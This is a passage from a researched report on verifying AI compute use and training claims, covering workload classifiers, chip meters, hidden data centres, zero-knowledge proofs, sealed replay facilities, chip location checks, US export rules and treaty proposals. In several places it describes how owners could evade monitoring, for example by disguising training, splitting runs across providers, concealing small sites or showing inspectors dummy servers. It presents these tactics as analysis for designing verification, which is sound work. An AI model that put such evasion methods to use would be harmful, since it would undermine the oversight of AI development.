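If the owner cooperates, software can use more data to classify the work. Ansari cites classifiers that used power draw, network traffic, how busy the chips were and similar measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

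Nobody has systematically tested how such classifiers perform when an owner disguises the work. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize as training, because the model spends much of it writing answers, as it would for customers.

Classifiers also depend on accurate data from the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a verifier can measure without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. In one method, the verifier gives the chip puzzles similar to those used in Bitcoin mining. A chip busy with other work should solve them more slowly, though slow answers wouldn't reveal what the other work was.

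A meter inside the chip would measure computing use more directly. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the easiest for a hostile owner to manipulate, since Nvidia designed them for debugging. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Together they would occupy less than 1% of the chip's area, but no working prototype exists.

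For rented chips, a regulator can start with the cloud provider's billing records. These already show which chips a customer used and for how long, so the regulator can work out the most training the customer could have done on them. The records don't cover companies that own their data centres, and a customer can split a large run between providers.

### What inspectors can see

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers, trace cables and look for broken seals. They can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by standing next to it, so inspection mainly helps make the other methods trustworthy. For example, inspectors can look for a second cable that would make the taps useless, or a second power line that would do the same to the power readings.

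Inspection alone is almost enough to verify that chips are off. *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes the simple approach to pausing AI development, in which the parties destroy the chips or switch them off and inspectors visit the large data centres to check. This approach also stops all the legitimate work those chips were doing.

### Data centres nobody declared

None of these methods works on a building that the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to go unnoticed by outsiders. The table shows its findings and how long each site would take to train the 70-billion-parameter model, at the same speed and utilisation as before.

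| Number of H100s | Power | What is visible outside | Time for 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 6 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 5 years |

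The limit of about 10,000 chips comes mainly from a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are less distinctive. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A foreign verifier would also need the local utility's cooperation to get the records, but it can take satellite pictures without permission.

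These limits apply to owners who don't try to hide their sites. If an owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. According to the table, even a 10,000-chip site could train the 70-billion-parameter model in under three weeks.

Sales records provide a second way to search. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. The sites in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15% of the total, although the catalogue was never meant to be complete.

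New chips are much easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If states tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

### How ready the methods are

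Two 2026 surveys rank these methods and seem to disagree. Ansari grades each method by how close it is to use. He considers cloud billing records and rough power monitoring usable now, as is workload classification if the owner cooperates. He rates classification that withstands deliberate evasion as near-term engineering and says meters inside chips still need research. These meters and cryptographic proofs of training are among the tools that a treaty between rivals would need most.

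Koopmanschap and Barten think controlling known data centres is already technically solvable, because they count switching off the chips as a last-resort solution. They think the search for hidden data centres is the part most likely to fail. Ansari, in contrast, grades tools for checking chips while they keep running. Restraint could therefore be verified much sooner in a state that would accept a shutdown than in one that wants to keep its data centres open for permitted work.

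*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment in new equipment. *A system overview* aims for a system that states could install in weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than a tenth of what the monitored hardware costs. Engineers still have to build a full prototype and test it against attacks. According to the AViD workshop report, Amodo Design, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring to develop prototype verification systems in May 2026.

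Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to affect the search for hidden data centres first. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is already hard to distinguish from a supermarket. If a model that now takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed only a tenth of that, such a site could train it in 18 days instead of six months.

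## How much does each check reveal to the inspector?

An inspector who replays a training run normally gets the developer's weights, data and methods, while a cryptographic proof or a power reading reveals very little. Every method reveals something, and even those meant to keep everything secret can expose a model's architecture or the dates of a training run.

Different parties have different secrets to protect. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, points out that the owner of a model wants to protect its architecture and weights, while the user wants to protect the data she submits. A developer also wants to protect its training methods, and a government may not want a rival to know how much computing power it can mobilise.

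| Method | What the verifier learns | Who must be trusted | What an honest prover risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers that any customer could get, and sometimes token probabilities | The provider, to treat auditors and customers alike | Imitation of the model, and clues to its size |
| Shared weights | The whole model | The verifier, to keep it safe | Theft of the model |
| Replayed transcript | Weights, data, code and settings | The verifier, to keep them safe | Theft of the model and its methods, exposure of private data |
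| Zero-knowledge proof | That the claim is true, and often the architecture | The cryptography and the code | Small leaks, or large ones if the prover's software has a bug |
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Theft of the model if the chip's protection fails |
| Hashed traffic | Hashes, and a verdict on each sample | Each side's own computers, the splitters and the guards | Theft of the stored traffic, including customers' data |
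| Power readings | How busy a site is, and when | The meter and its wiring | Exposure of its schedule and capacity |

Customers of a closed service can't replay its answers themselves because, as Song notes, they never have the weights, full prompt and random seed needed.

Hashing the traffic protects the prover's secrets from the verifier but creates a new risk for customers. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover has to store the original traffic, including people's conversations, for as long as the agreement requires. Someone could steal this archive, or a court could demand it.

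### What zero-knowledge proofs still give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the numbers in the calculation, but the verifier may still learn something from the proof's form, timing or absence.

The verifier checks a fixed set of equations whose number and arrangement follow from the model's layers, so they can reveal its architecture. FlashProve hides only the weights, Infobae reports. Revealing the architecture doesn't matter for Llama 4 Maverick, whose design is public, but the makers of closed models usually keep their designs secret.

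Song designed FlashProve-Next to hide the number and width of a model's layers, whether the model is a mixture of experts and which number format it uses. Every proof has the same size and number of checks, and the provider publishes only upper limits on the model's dimensions. But the current version's layouts for ordinary models reveal those models' rough dimensions, and Song has postponed a layout that would also hide the type of architecture.

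The time a proof takes can reveal information about the weights, because a program may finish sooner with some weights than with others. FlashProve does not remove this risk. In FlashProve-Next, the provider releases each proof at a fixed deadline, even if it is ready earlier. The provider also labels requests with random numbers, because customers could use consecutive numbers to work out how many requests other people were sending. The provider can meet the deadlines only if it has enough spare machines, which Song assumes but does not prove.

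A provider can leak information about its model even by failing to produce a proof. Suppose an honest provider fails to prove one response in a million because a rounding error was slightly too large. Whether this happens depends on the hidden numbers inside the model, so a customer learns something about those numbers from each failure. A customer who sends a million requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can choose prompts that make failures more likely. Announcing an outage whenever a proof fails doesn't help, because the customer would learn the same thing from the announcement. An outage is harmless only if its cause is unrelated to the hidden numbers, as with a power cut.

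Song therefore calculates rounding margins wide enough for every honest response to pass, provided that the chip's routines stay within published error bounds. In one test, 2,268 of 3,024 rows of results from two kinds of matrix multiplication fell outside those bounds while a small model was processing prompts with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. Song changed the required settings and doesn't claim full secrecy for a service whose routines break the bounds.

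FlashProve avoids this leak if the provider serves the integer model, because every honest answer then has a proof. If the provider serves the ordinary decimal model, the strict rule rejects practically every reply, as in the 192-reply test that Ticong describes. Such constant failure reveals little but makes the proofs useless. If some replies failed even under the looser rule, the failures could again depend on hidden numbers.

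These systems also protect the provider more than the customer. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that can hide a user's prompt from the verifier and outside auditors, but the provider still reads it, as with any cloud service. Some information leaks even when no proof is generated. Commercial services already report how many hidden reasoning tokens they charge for, so customers know how long the reasoning was.

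### Replay in a sealed facility

Proving all the work of a data centre would take far too much computation at present. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a sealed facility inside the prover's own premises, where computers can examine the secrets without letting them out. The verifier already has hashes of the data centre's traffic, and a check works as follows:

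1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, along with a description of the job and the settings needed to repeat it.
3. Each side's computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the job.
4. Each runs screening software, for example to check that the model is on an approved list.
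5. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the building only if they agree.

If the check finds no violation, the result could contain only the hashes the verifier picked. If it finds one, the result could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The prover fails outright if it can't supply the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. A replay that gives a different answer leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a technical fault. A disagreement between the two computers also leads to an investigation.

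Each side has to supply its own hardware. A machine fast enough to replay a large model is too complex for even its owner to secure fully against another state, so each side pairs a small, simple computer with ordinary AI chips. The small computer gives the chips the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so compromised chips can't simply return that result.

The verifier's computer has access to the prover's secrets, so the prover has to control how messages leave it. The prover retransmits each message with its own equipment, which removes any signal hidden in the message's timing or in the light that carries it. A splitter then sends a copy of the retransmitted message back to the verifier's computer, which can confirm that the prover didn't alter it.

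The verifier's computer could still leak information by failing on purpose, since the verifier would notice that no result came out. *A system overview* counts this as one bit per fault and proposes a limit on the number of faults. Suppose that the limit is ten a day and that each fault carries 20 bits, because the computer can also choose when to fail. Leaking a model of 1 TB would then take

8 × 10¹² ÷ (10 × 20) = 4 × 10¹⁰ days,

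or about 110 million years. But 200 bits a day is enough for a short fact, such as the number of chips in a training run. The facility can therefore protect weights much better than it can protect small secrets.

The choice of questions matters for the same reason. If the screening software checked whether the developer used a particular training technique, a single yes-or-no answer could reveal a trade secret. Both sides therefore need to approve the software, and the small computers can check that both have signed it.

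### Why rivals can't share one processor

A single computer that both sides trusted would make the facility much simpler, but each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with it. *A system overview* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Someone could also hide a flaw in a component design bought from another company or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and the owner couldn't repair either with a software update.

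Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. A warhead's radiation can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement can also reveal how the warhead works. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light. The warhead's owner must believe the box doesn't record anything else, and the inspector must believe the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. According to *A system overview*, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

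The sealed facility is also an information barrier, but unlike a warhead detector, it can't just repeat one fixed calculation. It has to run large models and accept new screening software as the rules change, which extremely simple chips can't do.

The traffic-hashing gateway and the sealed facility therefore use two computers, one trusted by each side. This works because digital data can be copied exactly, so each side can repeat the other's calculation and compare the results. The two sides still have to agree about the splitters and the building's cables, which are far easier to inspect than a processor.

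In another proposal, by Tlaie Boria in 2026, the prover would replay the work in a facility that relies on attestation. This would be simpler to set up, but the two states would again depend on a chip maker.

### Can better analysis make agreement harder?

In August 2026, Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did national-security work.

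Inspectors can learn more from the same data with better analysis. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival compared them with satellite images, hiring and publications. The rival could also keep the reports and analyse them again with better tools in ten years. But withholding data leaves more doubt about compliance, and Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use that doubt to demand more inspections.

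He compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help when instruments couldn't distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave opportunities for spying. The two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept. The governments never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

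Baker and colleagues were more hopeful a year earlier. They think states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance through several layers of checks that keep the underlying data confidential. They recognise that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They therefore propose monitoring only very large computing projects, strictly limiting what taps and sensors can do, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

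Daley's argument is convincing for data that goes straight to the inspector, but less so for analysis inside a sealed facility, where better analysis can improve detection without revealing more. For example, if engineers replaced approximate replay with exact replay, a cheat would have less room to hide data, but the inspector would still receive the same short verdict. Future analysis wouldn't reveal much from the stored hashes either, unless the data behind them was easy to guess.

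Adding layers is more of a problem, because each one gives a rival another source of information to combine with the rest. Interviews are particularly hard to filter, since an inspector can't forget an answer that revealed too much. Baker and colleagues also expect interviews to be among the checks that could start soonest.

Both sides of this debate depend on technology that nobody has tested fully, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but calls it a conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. *A system overview* argues that verification can leave some doubt, as long as the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is larger than the gain from cheating. That gives governments a reason to stop asking for more access at some point, though they may disagree about where,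 as they did in 1963.

### Why a coarse sensor can be preferable

A state that won't let a rival near its models might still accept a power meter. A meter that reports one of 1,000 levels every minute produces about 14,400 bits a day, or less than 2 KB, which is far too little to carry a model's weights or training data. The sensor itself sets this limit, so the state doesn't have to rely on the inspector's promise to ignore what it shouldn't see. A meter that took thousands of readings per second could identify the workload more accurately, but it might also reveal more about the developer's methods.

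Even a slow meter shows when large jobs start and stop, which is the kind of schedule Daley worries about. Reporting only a monthly total would hide the dates, but a violation could then be over before anyone noticed. By the earlier estimate, for example, a site with 100,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model in two days.

Coarse readings suit rules about quantity, such as a promise to keep a site switched off. *A system overview* argues that they are not enough for rules about which models a company may run or what customers may use them for, because permitted and forbidden jobs can use the same amount of computation. The parties could still begin with coarse readings and open the sealed facility only when the readings don't match the declared work. This would protect more secrets in ordinary times, but it would miss a violation that used no more power than the job it replaced.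 The facility would therefore also have to check some samples at random.

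## Which laws, export rules and proposed agreements depend on these checks?

Laws in Europe and the United States already depend on claims about how much computing power a developer used and what data it trained on, but regulators mostly rely on the developer's own figures. Export rules depend on where chips are and who uses them. Outside checks on chips' location are close to becoming routine, but checks on their use are not. If states that don't trust each other agreed to limit training, they would need both kinds of check.

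### What regulators take on trust

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion parameters crosses this threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. The developer does this calculation itself and has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have exceeded the threshold.

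Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make a false report riskier, but they don't give the Commission an independent figure to check it against. The finished weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, and the Act doesn't oblige developers to keep the checkpoints and data order needed to replay the training.

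The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they took the most from, and describe other sources more broadly. A novelist can't tell from this summary whether a developer used a particular book. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. As shown earlier, the tests available to the novelist miss most documents that a developer used only once.

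California has imposed similar duties since 1 January 2026. One law requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training datasets. Another, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and face penalties for false statements. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a published figure is wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

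On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but an auditor who reviews a company's procedures doesn't necessarily check its training records. A draft federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

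### Finding out where a chip is

The United States requires a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. Chips sold to third countries often don't stay with the approved buyer, although each sale is based on the claim that they will. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia's H100.

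The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge and relies on export documents, sellers' checks of their customers and a small number of visits. It has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones to China, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

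Avellar and Grunewald propose ten checks that could be in place within about a year. The cheapest way to watch many chips at once is to time their replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has. Because a signal can't travel faster than light,

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to tell neighbouring buildings apart.

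Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method can't locate a chip that is still in a crate, so a diversion during shipping would go unnoticed until the chip failed to report from its destination. An owner can also slow the replies to hide where a chip is. If the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, an unusually fast private line can make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Someone who takes over one of the trusted servers can also falsify its measurements.

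Under a lower-tech method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056), so owners could probably cope with a few more removals. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips.

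Avellar and Grunewald rate timed replies, return requests and on-site inspections as highly effective, meaning hard for even a well-funded state to evade. The ratings are their judgement rather than test results, and they look generous given the weaknesses of timed replies and the alleged fake inspection. The methods would be stronger together, because an odd reply from a chip could trigger a return request and a missing chip could trigger an inspection.

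### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these ideas into law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote.

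The Act would leave much open, as an earlier version shows. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be timed replies, periodic audits, or periodic statements by a reliable US-headquartered company that every chip is accounted for. The last option would again rely on a company's own report. The text doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes, or features such as a kill switch that might limit what a chip can do. Where necessary, the department would also support research into better mechanisms.

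Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the logic of spot checks. Rehman also notes that the original bill allowed 180 days instead of a year, and that the department is allowed but not required to keep a register of every exported chip. Such a register would later help check compliance with a treaty.

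In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

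Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date. Customers can use the software to show BIS where their chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips.

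China objects to tracking features because a US company, answerable to the US government, would control them. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in summer 2025 over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Even if Nvidia is right, a treaty between the two countries couldn't reuse a system unchanged if one side's supplier runs the servers. The June version of the Act also leaves out chips inside the United States, which China would want a treaty to cover.

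### Why a location doesn't show what a chip computes

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while it trains a model for a company in Beijing, because the company can rent the computing power over the internet without moving hardware across a border. The chip's signed reply identifies it and shows its maximum possible distance from the verifier, but it doesn't show what program the chip is running, what data it is using or who is paying.

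Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

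At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold. The chip limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer might stay below it at each of several unconnected sites, though it would then be harder to use them all for one training run.

Under the rule, BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and a data centre that won't provide them counts as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving a restricted customer. But ownership records can't show whether an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops, applies, because that depends on what the chips compute.

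BIS may also have lacked the power to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Another bill attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also includes provisions on remote access.

Only two of the ten near-term methods address use, and Avellar and Grunewald rate neither as highly effective. One compares the customer's stated purpose with its line of business, which a front company can defeat. The other audits cloud providers' records to calculate how many FLOP each customer used. Providers would have to share information, because a customer can split its work among them, and the records would still not show what the computing was for. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons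 development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power.

Industry would resist going further. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece by the trade group ITI, objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". ITI argues that even the suggestion of reporting customers' tasks to Washington would make foreign buyers trust American technology less. This is a lobby's view, but China has a similar worry.

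### What an agreement would need

Proposals for international agreements range from telling other states about large training runs to switching off the chips. The table compares four possible commitments, using the methods described earlier.

| Commitment | What the verifier must establish | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify others of runs above a threshold | No large run is absent from the list | Billing records, chip sales records, satellite images | A full account of what each chip did |
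| Keep every run below a cap | Declared runs are as small as claimed and don't add up to a bigger one | Replay of small models | Replay or proofs for leading models, tamper-resistant meters |
| Stop training but keep services running | No chip is training | Rough classification of work, if the owner cooperates | Classification that withstands disguise, tested network taps |
| Switch off the chips | Known chips are off and no others are running | Inspectors and power meters | A reliable search for smaller hidden sites |

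Fully checking a notification duty is almost as hard as checking a cap, because both depend on finding training runs that nobody declared. For a cap, the verifier must also link runs that continue from one another, since a developer could stop just below the limit, save the weights and continue under another name. Every declared run therefore needs a record of where its starting weights came from.

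Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, and four include kill switches, which China accused Nvidia of building into its chips. The proposals contain more measures for supervising known data centres than for finding hidden ones, although finding them is the part most likely to fail.

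### Build the checks first, or start with a shutdown?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that an agreement would need credible monitoring to be effective, and that export controls offer a chance to test the methods now. This is the case for building verification before negotiations get serious, and export enforcement would benefit even if no treaty followed. But export controls give practice mainly in tracking chips, while a cap on training depends on knowing what the chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald also say that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in the 2027 budget year wouldn't fully close the agency's resource gap.

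Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports those who don't want to wait for better monitoring tools. Governments can switch off the chips in any data centre that monitoring can't clear, and halt the production of new chips if tracking fails. Better tools would then let more of the permitted work resume. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would probably decide whether any government agreed to a shutdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

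Others doubt that states would let rivals inspect them closely enough. Daley's example of the 1963 test-ban talks supports this doubt, and no one has yet built the sealed facilities meant to solve the problem.

President Trump opposes limits in principle. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His government calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Better verification removes one objection to limits, but not the main objection of someone who thinks limits would do more harm than the risks they address.

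The United States and China have nevertheless agreed to a new dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

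Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. Neither that agreement nor the aims Bessent listed would limit training or put inspectors in data centres. The incident channel would depend on each government reporting its own accidents.
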